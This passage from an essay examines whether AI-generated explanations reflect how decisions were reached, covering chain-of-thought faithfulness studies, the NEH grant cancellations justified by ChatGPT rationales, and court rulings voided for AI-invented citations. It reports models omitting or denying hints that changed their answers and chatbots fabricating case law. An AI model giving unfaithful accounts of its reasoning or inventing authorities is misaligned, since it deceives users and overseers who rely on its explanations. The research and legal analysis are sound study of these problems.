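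The experiments above show several ways in which an AI's explanation can fail to reflect how it reached its answer. At MIT Solve, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning first, then a short explanation, and then the score that determined its recommendation. The text therefore influenced the score, although Lane and colleagues caution that it was not a trace of how the model decided. Marusich and colleagues prompted the model to give its prediction first and then argue for it, so the argument could not have affected the prediction, though it could still have been an accurate report, as a person's later account can be. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study saw an edited version of the AI's reasoning, as users of commercial chatbots often do, and information can also be lost in the editing.

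Researchers can't simply read a model's reasons off its internal calculations, so they often test whether its explanations are faithful by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the reasoning the model wrote before answering mentions the hint. The reasoning is unfaithful if it leaves out the hint and presents C as the result of working through the problem.

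The AI company Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39 percent of the time. Accounts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so length was not a sign of honesty. Both models date from early 2025 and their makers have since replaced them several times, so these percentages can't be taken as rates for the models of late 2026.

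Walden (2026), in *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, went further and asked models about the hints directly. The models often denied relying on a hint that had demonstrably changed their answers, even when the instructions allowed them to use it. "Lie" is a strong word for this, because it implies that the model knows its denial is false. If a person made such a denial, we would want to know whether it was pretext or confabulation, but it's not obvious how to draw that distinction for a model.

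*GRAPHIONALE* (2026) shows, almost incidentally, that a model can write an orderly case for a conclusion it did not reach. To make their materials, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a question and an answer, which was sometimes wrong, and had it write a rationale for that answer. The researchers supplied the conclusion, but the rationale presented it as following from premises. Simon did much the same on his Monday with a conclusion that came from the system. Because the model was following instructions, the result doesn't show how often it rationalizes without being told to.

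Coders examined 60 of these rationales that argued for wrong answers. Half drew a false conclusion from sound evidence, 43 percent contained false or invented evidence, and 17 percent left out a critical constraint. These faults were almost absent from the 120 rationales for correct answers. A careful reader could therefore catch many bad rationales without knowing anything about the model. But she couldn't catch an unfaithful rationale for a correct answer this way, because it may contain nothing false.

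Other evidence suggests that the hint test is less discouraging than it looks. The evaluation group METR argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the usual hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. When METR used hints that were hard to decode, the decoding almost always appeared in the model's written reasoning. However, many official decisions are probably closer to the simple-hint cases, because a claimant's postcode or a previous refusal on her record can sway a system without any long calculation.

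An explanation's omissions matter because people focus on what it mentions. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when its explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted features relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate. If explanations that mention gender provoke suspicion, a biased system whose explanations never mention it may escape notice.

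### From the model's process to the officer's letter

A reason repeated from an AI's explanation is what it appears to be only if the explanation reflects what produced the recommendation and the person has assessed the explanation for herself. How much each condition matters depends on who the letter attributes the reason to.

Suppose the system actually recommended refusal because a faulty data field recorded the claimant as having withdrawn an earlier claim, and the paragraph about the physiotherapist is unfaithful. Rosa opens the report, weighs it against the family doctor's letter, and is convinced. The walk to the shops is now her genuine reason. She can honestly give it to the claimant as her own, but she can't honestly say it is why the system recommended refusal.

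Suppose the paragraph is perfectly faithful, and Simon pastes it into the letter without opening the file. The claimant receives an accurate account of the system's reasons, but the letter is in Simon's name and he has none of those reasons himself. If he told her that the system had produced the paragraph and that he had relied on it, he would be honest about his deference, and she would know what to challenge. That letter would still depend entirely on the explanation being faithful, because nobody has checked the case independently.

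An unfaithful explanation could mislead Rosa too. The one she read directed her to the physiotherapist's report and gave her no reason to look at the data field. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study had formed their own view before they saw any AI reasoning, and it still led some of them away from what only they knew. Anyone whose stated reasons closely match the system's could therefore be asked what she considered that the system's paragraph leaves out. Rosa can mention the doctor's letter and explain why it did not change her mind, while Simon can offer only the four sentences.

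## The US humanities grants cancelled on ChatGPT's rationales

In April 2025 US officials did something like what Simon did when they cancelled over 1,400 humanities grants in a few days. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, had already awarded the grants, worth more than $100 million, to scholars, writers and museums. For hundreds of them, the reason on file was a sentence that ChatGPT had written. Scholarly associations and grant recipients sued, and lawyers questioned the officials under oath. On 7 May 2026 the federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs in American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities (*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*).

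### From a spreadsheet to a letter

An NEH grant normally passes through panels of outside experts, the agency's staff and a council of private citizens before the agency's chair approves it. Adam Wolfson, who has served as acting chair, testified that chairs accept the council's recommendations more than 90 percent of the time because they trust the experts' review. But the experts have read the applications, so the chair can ask them for reasons based on the application itself.

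In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), meaning efforts to include groups that institutions have tended to exclude. NEH staff reviewed the grants made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection with DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Trump had set up in his executive office, met the agency's leaders. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, managed grants or reviewed humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grants for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot" and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". They worked from short project descriptions in a spreadsheet, and Cavanaugh testified that they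 did not look at the applications or the projects' websites.

Fox then turned to the grants the staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a yes or no with a brief explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

One of the projects was a history of how plastics companies persuaded American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes. ChatGPT answered yes, explaining that the description "highlights how the plastics industry influenced municipal government officials". It also answered yes to an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome, saying that the project "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". Both explanations summarize their projects fairly well, but neither connects the project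 to DEI. A careful reader would have noticed this without knowing anything about ChatGPT or reading the grant applications.

McMahon thought it would not be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the men wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and had supplied them. The evidence she describes doesn't test that idea, and ChatGPT sometimes answered no. The words "at all" may be enough to explain the strange answers, since almost any project about people has some connection with diversity.

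Fox copied the explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale", merged them with the staff's ratings, and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written any of the rationales, and he responded to them as if they were a person's reasoning. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant whose rationale showed no DEI component, but he deferred to Fox: "Either way, as you’ve made clear, it’s your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected McDonald's recommendation.

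DOGE drafted the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency. The version McMahon reproduces doesn't mention DEI. It told recipients that their grant no longer served the agency's priorities, that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms, and that the agency was redirecting its money towards the President's agenda. DOGE had not checked whether any recipient had broken the terms of a grant. The historian of plastics therefore received a false accusation that he or she could only deny, and never saw ChatGPT's rationale, which a reply could have refuted.

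Officials relied on ChatGPT for only some of the cancellations. They had flagged 1,057 grants as related to DEI, some of them through the staff's own ratings. They cancelled most of the others because the agency had awarded them while Joe Biden was president. Officials kept only about 40 grants from those years.

### Who could have explained a cancellation

If the historian had telephoned on 3 April to ask why the grant was cancelled, Fox could have answered truthfully that ChatGPT had said yes. That is a poorer answer than Tom's, because Tom knows how often appeal tribunals overturn his system's recommendations. Fox had no record of ChatGPT's accuracy at this task and did not know what question it was answering, so he could not cite its reliability as a reason for deferring to it.

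Fox and Cavanaugh did have a genuine reason for the policy as a whole. They wanted to cancel whatever related to DEI or came from the Biden years, and Cavanaugh agreed under questioning that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. They held that reason at the time, and it plainly affected their decisions. But they had no reason of their own for thinking that the policy covered a grant like the one for the Roman laws.

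When lawyers questioned Fox, he defended some of ChatGPT's answers. One concerned a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which white attackers killed dozens of Black people in Louisiana. "It's focused on a singular race", he said. That may have been his original reason, and his keyword searches suggest that he was looking for such subjects before he used ChatGPT. He may instead have seen a "yes" with his name attached and worked out why it must have been right, as people in the choice blindness experiments did with answers they had never given. The court did not need to decide between these explanations, because cancelling a grant for its focus on one race is unlawful in either case.

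McDonald testified that he "was the final decider", but he rejected several of the rationales. One project would have digitized old medical books with movable paper flaps, and ChatGPT had connected the project with DEI because it promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McDonald said that this "mischaracterizes the grant". When lawyers asked why a grant for new encyclopedia entries on the Revolutionary era in Virginia had survived while others had not, he had no idea.

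McMahon treated that inability as evidence that McDonald had not made the decisions, and called his name on the letters a "fig leaf". On its own, it is weak evidence, because an official who had decided 1,400 cases himself might forget most of them. The email of 1 April is much stronger evidence, because McDonald wrote it before the letters went out and had no lawsuit in mind.

### The defence that ChatGPT did it

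The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting of the grants by viewpoint. It said Fox had used the program only to identify the context in which a grant might relate to DEI, and Fox called the answers an "intermediary step".

McMahon found "not a scintilla of evidence" that either man had meaningfully reviewed whether a rationale made sense. Neither Fox nor the government could point to one case in which Fox had read a rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant. She compared the defence to a character of the comedian Flip Wilson who blamed the devil for her behaviour. She wrote that ChatGPT was "the Government’s chosen instrument". DOGE had picked it, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers, so in constitutional law the classifications were the government's own.

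The ruling settles who is responsible for the reason, but not whether anyone held it. The court attributes the sentence about Roman law to the government even though, as far as the evidence shows, nobody ever believed it. This is much better for the people affected than letting the government disown ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans and no for a reading programme for veterans and others in West Texas. If the government could disown those answers, it could use software to discriminate by race and leave nobody to sue.

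The government's lawyers also offered better-sounding reasons for the cancellations, such as rewarding merit and cutting waste. McMahon found no evidence that DOGE had compared the merit of any projects before it acted.

### What the judgment decided and what it left open

The judgment rests on three grounds. The cancellations violated the First Amendment, because officials targeted grants for their perceived viewpoint and their association with the previous administration. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because officials used race, religion, sex and similar characteristics to choose what to cancel. They also exceeded DOGE's legal powers, because Congress had given authority over the grants to the agency's chair and none to DOGE.

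The plaintiffs had also claimed that cancelling grants in bulk, without considering each one, was "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make decisions. This claim comes closest to the question of whether officials had real reasons, but the court did not decide it. In 2025 the Supreme Court had issued two emergency orders suggesting that some disputes over cancelled grants belong in a different court, which handles money claims against the government. The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, conceded that those orders appeared to rule out its claim for now and reserved the right to raise it on appeal. McMahon said she would wait for the Supreme Court to settle the matter, since the plaintiffs would gain nothing more by winning on this ground.

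The case is a weaker precedent on AI advice than many people might assume. If McDonald had typed the prompts himself and signed the letters willingly, the ground about DOGE's powers would not have applied. If his prompts had asked which projects were behind schedule, the free speech and equal protection grounds would probably not have applied either. An agency head who cancelled a thousand grants that way, without checking any of the answers, would face only the claim that the court left undecided.

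The judge ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but did not order it to pay out the money. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the government appealed to the Second Circuit appeals court on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August. ACLS, the association the case is named after, has been pursuing a separate appeal about closed NEH offices and discontinued programmes.

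### Reasons supplied after the decision

US courts must judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it made the decision, a rule that is older than the Administrative Procedure Act. The Supreme Court applied it in SEC v. Chenery Corporation (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought while the company was reorganizing, because it thought established court rulings about trustees required this. The Court held that they did not, and it refused to uphold the order on another ground that the Commission's lawyers later offered, the agency's own experience of such reorganizations.

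The managers gained little from this, because the Commission reconsidered and reached the same result. This time it based its explanation on its own experience, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1947. Agencies that lose under the Chenery rule often make the same decision again with a better explanation.

Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983) added a standard for the explanation itself. A federal agency had dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, because it expected manufacturers to choose belts that people would detach. It had never considered requiring airbags. The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation that rationally connects the facts it found to its choice. ChatGPT's sentence about the plastics industry would clearly fail that standard, but a well-written sentence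 might pass even if nobody had thought about it.

English courts have a similar rule where a statute requires officials to give reasons with their decision. In R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov (1995), a man who had left Greece with his family, complaining of harassment by relatives, asked the council for housing. The council refused, saying it was not satisfied that the harassment had happened. After the man went to court, a housing officer swore that he had assumed the account was true and had refused because the family could reasonably have stayed in Greece anyway. The Court of Appeal would not let the council rely on this explanation. Officials may clarify their reasons or correct a writing error, but they generally may not tell the court that their real reasons were quite different from those they gave.

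If that housing officer was telling the truth, the court disregarded his genuine reason and judged the decision on one that had played no part in it. Even when the result seems perverse, the rule makes officials settle on a reason before they announce a decision, and it gives the person affected a fixed reason to challenge. It isn't designed to find out what officials were thinking.

This is also why the rule offers so little protection against Simon. He wrote his paragraph after he had decided, but courts normally date the decision from the letter, which includes the paragraph. The rule also would not exclude a paragraph that the system had written for him before he signed. If an agency sent out refusals without reasons and had a chatbot write the reasons after somebody sued, the rule would exclude them. Chenery was harder to satisfy when an agency could produce reasons in time only by having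 a person go through the file.

In the grants case, the rule led to a fuller record. The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none of them explained how anyone had chosen the grants. In December 2025 McMahon held that she could not review the decision on that record, because a court may not fill the gap with later rationalizations, and she ordered the government to produce the rest. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which were the first in the official record to show that Fox had used ChatGPT.

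### What officials must do before they sign

Another line of cases concerns whether the person who signs a decision has to think about the matter at all. In Morgan v. United States (1936), businesses at the Kansas City stockyards complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their maximum charges without hearing or reading the evidence, although a statute entitled them to a full hearing. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that he must consider the evidence and arguments. The Court allowed subordinates to sift and analyse the material for him.

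The Secretary then had to testify. He said he had read parts of the bulky record to get the gist and had taken the businesses' written arguments home to read. He said the order was his independent conclusion, based on the findings of his department's staff. Many officials who work with AI could give a similar answer, with the findings coming from an AI system instead of staff.

The Court soon discouraged such questioning, saying in 1938 that judges should not probe the Secretary's mental processes if he had given the hearing the law required. Lawyers questioned him at length again in the same dispute, and in 1941 the Court said that this should never have happened, because judges may not be questioned in that way and officials deserve the same respect. Courts also presume that officials have done their duty, which includes considering what they sign, but this presumption can be overcome.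 In Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe (1971), the Court allowed questioning after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, or where an agency had made no formal findings and there might be no other way to learn why it acted.

So a US official who holds this kind of hearing has a duty to consider the case, but the people affected can rarely find out whether he did. A court would presume that Simon had read the file. His claimant could overcome that presumption only with evidence such as a log showing that he never opened it, and she would need to know that the log existed. It is uncertain whether a log would be strong enough evidence.

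AI-written reasons make the problem worse. The plaintiffs in the grants case got to question Fox and McDonald after the government produced a record that contained nothing about how anyone chose the grants. An agency that put a plausible AI-written paragraph in every file, and handed the files over when asked, might never have to let its officials testify, and it would look more careful than an agency with honest gaps in its records.

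The Supreme Court did question an official's stated reason in Department of Commerce v. New York (2019). Wilbur Ross, then Secretary of Commerce, wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights law. Documents showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. The Court found that the evidence could have supported his decision, but by five votes to four it refused to accept a contrived reason for it. McMahon quotes the Court's statement that giving reasons is supposed to produce "genuine justifications for important decisions". She used the case to explain why she needed the full record, but pretext is not one of the grounds of her judgment.

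The census ruling would be difficult to use against officials who follow AI advice. The Court accepted that an official may have unstated reasons besides the stated one, and it had documents that did not match Secretary Ross's account, because Ross was concealing a purpose. Simon clicks out of habit, so a search of his emails would turn up no hidden motive. If he read the system's paragraph before he signed, he can even truthfully say that he had it in mind.

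### Reasons without anyone who reasoned

In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, the law professor Frank Pasquale (2025) argues that courts should ask for more than a satisfactory explanation. He thinks that in many cases the law should require a human to have worked out the reasons in response to the affected person's arguments. He makes an exception for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as whether to grant a fishing licence, as long as people can appeal to a human reasonably soon.

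His main example is Nevada's plan to use a Google AI service in appeals over unemployment benefits. The system would read the hearing transcript and the documents, recommend a result and write an analysis. A human referee would then sign or revise the ruling. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. One danger is that a referee signs a ruling with a factual mistake that nobody can later correct, because a reviewing court may not substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

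Pasquale expects the objection that judges have always had clerks to draft for them. He answers that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has experienced, while a language model predicts the next word and has never felt the loss of an income. This doesn't seem decisive. The model's paragraph may express nobody's reasons when it is generated, but a referee who checks it against the transcript and agrees with it has reasons of her own, as Rosa did.

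His other answer is stronger, because it concerns what the referee has to do. In Tickner v Chapman, an Australian case about land that Aboriginal women held sacred, a statute required a government minister to consider the representations people had sent in, but he had relied on a summary. The judges held that a minister may have help finding out what the documents contain but must "apply his own mind to the issues". "A mere summary of them cannot suffice", one judge wrote, because the minister would then be considering someone else's view of the representations. Even a perfectly accurate AI summary would not meet that standard.

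Pasquale admits that the standard is hard to apply. In another Australian case, Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection, the material ran to more than 700 pages, and Pasquale thinks it would be excessive to make a minister read them all. The court could still judge whether the minister had done enough, because it could work out from the evidence that he had spent at most 43 minutes on two people's cases. It held that this was too short for the thought the law required and set his decisions aside. A court could draw the same inference from an AI system's timestamps, though a short time is better evidence that an official did not think about a case than a long time is that she did.

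US law gives Pasquale's argument less support. He points out that State Farm requires an agency to "articulate" its explanation, and takes the word to suggest thinking as well as supplying a rationale. This reading relies heavily on one verb, and he acknowledges that American cases emphasize explanation where Australian ones emphasize consideration. British and Australian courts, unlike American ones, can also overturn a decision because an official followed a policy or a tool so rigidly that she never exercised her own discretion. European data protection law puts further duties on public bodies.

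He also discusses the case for tolerating rubber-stamping. The legal scholar Adam Samaha has argued that it can be a sensible way for overworked officials to reach decent decisions without too much time or expense. Samaha considered "thoughtfulness audits" to catch officials who sign without thinking, but doubted that anyone could define the offence or prove it without great effort or expense. It would be easy to measure that a referee spent five minutes on each ruling, but whether that was enough would depend on whether she had conducted the hearing herself. If she had, she would already have listened to the claimant and might need only a few minutes to see whether the draft was right. A referee who first saw the case on the screen could do little more in five minutes than read what the system had written.

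## Judges and arbitrators who relied on AI

Lawyers sum up the duty in the Kansas City stockyards case as "whoever decides must hear." It follows from an older rule that a tribunal must listen to both sides, since a person hasn't really had a hearing if someone who wasn't listening made the decision. Agency heads get some latitude because nobody expects them to read every file. Judges and arbitrators get less because hearing cases is their job, and the parties to an arbitration have usually chosen the person they want to decide. In 2026 courts in Quebec, India and South Africa each dealt with a decision that cited cases nobody could find.

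### Three decisions with invented authorities

In the Quebec dispute, the care home operator Centre de Santé Osman claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority for places in the home during a period before its first resident arrived. Osman's contract allowed 90 days to give written notice of a disagreement. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, but Osman's trade association did not send the notice until August 2024. The parties chose an arbitrator from a list of ten. After a half-day hearing in July 2025, he dismissed the claim as too late.

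Quebec courts may annul an arbitrator's award if he departed from the procedure the parties agreed on, but they may not reconsider whether he was right. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the arbitrator had supported his own analysis with four decisions that did not exist and one article that nobody could find. Judge Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court asked whether there had been a significant breach, whether it undermined the integrity of the arbitration, and how far it affected the award.

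The health authority argued that Sheehan needed an expert witness before he could conclude that the arbitrator had used AI. Sheehan replied that a civil case requires proof only on a balance of probabilities. Every source behind the arbitrator's own reasoning was fictitious, so Sheehan thought it inevitable that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to check the result. On 22 April, Sheehan annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

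That inference goes further than the evidence. The invented citations show that the arbitrator didn't look up his authorities, but they don't show whether he or the chatbot decided that the claim was late. Osman had missed a 90-day limit by about two and a half years, so the arbitrator could have made up his mind at the hearing and then asked a chatbot for case law to support him. The conclusion would then have been his own, and only the legal support a post hoc rationalization. The judgment includes no account from the arbitrator of how he wrote the award. That gap may not matter to the result, because *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* (Ziegler and Cyr, 2026) reads the ruling as treating delegation and a failure to verify the AI's reasoning as separate grounds for annulment.

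Sheehan also thought a party could reasonably believe that a closer look at the case law would have made the arbitrator reconsider. Yet real case law supported the same conclusion as the invented cases. Earlier in his judgment, Sheehan cited a 2012 appeal ruling that had enforced a 120-day notice clause against a contractor and rejected the legal argument Osman was making. A new arbitrator could dismiss the claim again and cite that ruling. Osman lost the chance that the first arbitrator would find the decision hard to justify. Sheehan quoted the Quebec Court of Appeal's observation that people often discover a first impression was wrong only when they try to write reasons for it.

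In August 2024, a tribunal in Mumbai relied on six precedents to open insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed another company's bank loans. An appeal tribunal listed all six in its own ruling a year later and noticed nothing wrong. When a suspended director of the guarantor appealed again, the Supreme Court of India looked up the six precedents (*Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd*, 2026). Three didn't exist, and the other three didn't contain the paragraphs that the tribunal had attributed to them. The bank swore that its lawyers had not cited any of the six and that the tribunal had found them through its own research.

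On 2 July the court held that a decision relying on even "an iota" of such material "is no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the material affected the result. The court set aside both rulings and told the Mumbai tribunal to decide the application again, preferably within two weeks. According to Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents*, the same two judges had already taken up a trial court's order based on four fabricated judgments, which may help explain their severity.

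The appeal tribunal also had a reason that did not depend on the invented cases. The deed of guarantee provided that the guarantee would survive a merger of the guarantor with another company, and the director was relying on a merger. That reason came from the case itself and may have been sufficient, but the Supreme Court expressed no view on it. Under the Court's strict rule, judges don't have to guess what a tribunal would have decided without the fake material, and every tribunal has a strong motive to check. But the rule also meant that the bank had to start again almost two years after winning.

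In a Johannesburg case about school fees, a wealthy father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge (a practising lawyer sitting temporarily as a judge) ordered that they stay. In March 2026 he ruled that his order would apply while the father tried to appeal. The father's lawyers then found eleven errors in the March judgment. Most were wrong references to real cases, or quotations combined from several cases. Five paragraphs cited a case that didn't exist, "Lubbe v Volkswagon". The judgment attributed some of the faulty references to the mother's barrister, but both sides agreed that the barrister had not supplied them.

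Three judges heard the appeal and dismissed it on 31 July. Judge Wright (2026), in *FJL v TGO*, wrote for himself and a colleague that the order was correct, and declined to discuss AI. Judge Ingrid Opperman, writing separately, thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the non-existent case but made no finding, because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to respond. If she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that the father had lost his constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute. This remark doesn't bind later courts, because the result didn't depend on it.

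Opperman then reconsidered the March order under the real case law and agreed with it. She sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers, so that it could investigate the acting judge. Her approach kept the children in school and still gave the father a reconsideration of his case. It also avoided a difficulty with the Indian rule. The father's lawyers conceded that the faulty judgment was still a judgment, with good reason, since he had an automatic right of appeal only if there was an order to appeal against.

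### A judgment in which every citation is real

Suppose a judge uploads the file of a contract dispute to an AI system and asks who should win. The system drafts a twenty-page judgment in favour of the seller. Every case in the draft exists and supports the point it is cited for. The judge signs after reading only the last line of the draft and none of the file.

| Ruling | What makes a decision defective | What the court did | Does the test cover this judge? |
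|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Superior Court | A significant breach of procedure, weighed by its effect on the arbitration and the award | Annulled the award and ordered a new arbitrator | Probably, with proof |
| Supreme Court of India | Any reliance on invented precedents | Set aside both rulings and sent the case back | No |
| Opperman in *FJL v TGO* | A machine was the true decision-maker | Made no finding, reconsidered the order and upheld it | Yes, with proof |

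India's rule would not void this judge's decision because nothing in it is fake. The court would surely disapprove of how she reached it, since it insisted on "total and absolute control over adjudication" by humans. But it declared decisions void only for relying on fake material, and it said that its ruling had no bearing on the rightful use of AI. The rule tests whether a judge's citations are real, not whether she had genuine reasons, so it would void the decision of a judge who listened to witnesses for a week and reasoned everything out for herself but included one invented case from a colleague's memo.

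Sheehan held that parties are entitled to expect the person they chose to make the decision. That principle covers her, or at least an arbitrator who behaved as she did. It would be difficult to show an effect on the award, because if the AI's analysis was correct, the seller will say that a diligent arbitrator would have reached the same result. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* compares the ruling with practice under the New York Convention, the treaty on enforcing foreign arbitral awards. Some courts applying the treaty require proof that the outcome would have been different without the irregularity. Under that standard, an unread award would stand whenever the AI was right. Sheehan required less, but he left open whether a correct decision might stand despite such a breach on an ordinary appeal, where the higher court can check the law itself.

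Opperman's test fits the hypothetical best because it depends on who decided. It becomes harder to apply once the judge does some reading. If she reads the file and the draft and agrees with the draft, she has reasons of her own, as Rosa did. If she reads only the draft, she can assess its logic but has to trust its description of the evidence. *The right to a human judge*, an article by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, proposes that a judgment is machine-made when the judge draws so heavily on the output that the real consideration happened outside a judge's mind. That would settle the hypothetical, but whether the judgment is machine-made when the judge read only the draft would still be a matter of degree.

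### What a losing party can prove

All three cases came to light because somebody looked up the citations. The hypothetical judge leaves no such clue. An AI system that searches a legal database and checks each case before citing it would leave none either, and a careless judge could avoid leaving one by running a draft through a citation checker. The known cases are therefore those in which the tool was unreliable and the user didn't check its output, so they provide very little evidence of how often judges adopt AI conclusions. The Quebec Superior Court's *AI Pilot Project* reports that by 2024 several of the court's judges were using AI tools personally, without any oversight, though it doesn't follow that they had AI write their reasons.

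Wrong citations are also weak evidence of AI use, because people mistype. Opperman's own judgment dates one case to 2014 in her table of the acting judge's errors and to 2024 in a footnote, but this doesn't suggest that AI wrote the judgment. A typing error is much less likely to produce a case that never existed, which is presumably why she singled out the Lubbe reference.

Better evidence is mostly unavailable. Webber Wentzel points out that South African courts keep judges' deliberations confidential, that judges don't disclose what their clerks contributed, and that a litigant has to overcome a presumption that judges honour their oath. Under official guidance in England and Wales, judges generally need not describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, including work done with AI. New Zealand's guidance states that judges need not disclose using a chatbot. In Quebec, confidentiality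 counted against the arbitrator because Sheehan treated the duty to keep deliberations secret as one reason why nobody else may write the award, but the same secrecy makes it hard to find out when somebody else has written it.

Employers can sometimes supply the missing evidence. The health authority in the Quebec case relied on rulings about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays visa applications to Canadian immigration officers. Applicants had complained that the software decided their cases, but they lost because the evidence showed that officers made the decisions. The immigration department had built Chinook and could explain what it did. When a judge uses a commercial chatbot on her own, her court has no comparable evidence.

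Some institutions want judges to disclose their use of AI. Council of Europe guidelines guarantee access to a human judge. According to the law firm Webber Wentzel, they also give parties a right to know which parts of a ruling were prepared with AI. Press reports say that a draft South African policy would require judges to name the tool and state what it contributed. Webber Wentzel knows of no binding rule of this kind anywhere.

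Disclosure would work well for judges who use AI carefully and have little to hide, but our hypothetical judge has strong reasons not to disclose. A judge who read an AI draft before forming a view might also sincerely report that the system only helped with the wording, and the choice blindness experiments give us little reason to trust her on that. The explanation itself may also be AI-generated. The Supreme Court of India recounts an English case from 2026 in which a law firm submitted an invented quotation from a statute and, when the court asked about it, sent a misleading explanation that its software had produced.

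### Clerks, assistants and copied submissions

Courts have long accepted help with writing reasons, so anyone who objects to AI drafts has to explain why they are different. Sheehan allowed for help from research assistants, clerks and translators, and even for notes prepared by the parties' lawyers, as long as the person who decides remains responsible for the writing.

A South African dispute over the sale of a business for almost 50 million rand tested how much an arbitrator may rely on an assistant. Smalberger (2002) recounts in *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd and Another v Diversified Health Systems* that the sellers lost an arbitration and at first complained only that the arbitrator had made gross mistakes. After they received his bill, with a schedule of the hours worked by his assistant, Dario Milo, they claimed that the award was really Milo's.

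In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (2026), Milo describes writing the first draft of an arbitrator's award, based on the arbitrator's views and under his direction. The arbitrator then restructured the draft and made substantive edits. The appeal court upheld the award because the parties had agreed that an assistant would do substantive work. Milo quotes the court as saying that the ultimate question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

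Milo is hardly a neutral witness, but the order of events he describes is important. In his account, the arbitrator first said what he thought, and the assistant then put it into words. A judge who gives an AI system her conclusion and grounds, then corrects its draft, does much the same. The hypothetical judge instead asked the system what to conclude.

The order of events can't be the whole answer, though, because clerks in some courts write memos recommending a result before the judge has formed a view, and nobody annuls the judgments that follow. Courts may have been too relaxed about this, since delegating the reasons reinforced judges' bias in Liu's experiment. But a judge can ask a clerk why she preferred one witness to another and get an answer from the person who formed the preference. An AI system will also give an explanation, but it may not accurately describe how the system produced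 the draft.

Consent also matters in arbitration. Milo gives the example of an AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association has offered since November 2025 for small construction disputes in which nobody needs to testify. The system summarizes each side's submissions, the parties check the summaries, and a human arbitrator reviews and finalizes the draft award. Unlike a defendant in an ordinary court, the parties have agreed to this process, and they can correct the AI's account of their case before anyone relies on it.

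The most awkward precedent for critics of AI drafting is Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2013. A family had sued over a birth that left their son with brain damage. The trial judge ruled for them, and 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his reasons came almost word for word from their written submissions. An appeal court ordered a new trial because of the copying, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Courts presume that a judge has done his job, as Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?*, explains. To displace the presumption, a litigant must show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not put his mind to the issues and decided them independently. The trial judge had rejected some of the family's arguments, which suggested that he had been thinking. (The Supreme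 Court went on to overturn most of his findings of liability for ordinary legal errors, leaving one doctor liable.)

Lee, a Canadian lawyer, thinks a judgment written with AI would probably fail the Cojocaru test, but that conclusion seems hasty, because the presumption would protect our hypothetical judge completely unless somebody found out what she had done. The sign of independent thought that reassured the Supreme Court would also be weaker evidence in her case. An AI system can easily write a judgment that rejects two of the seller's arguments and accepts the others, so the text would look independent even though the judge had read none of it.

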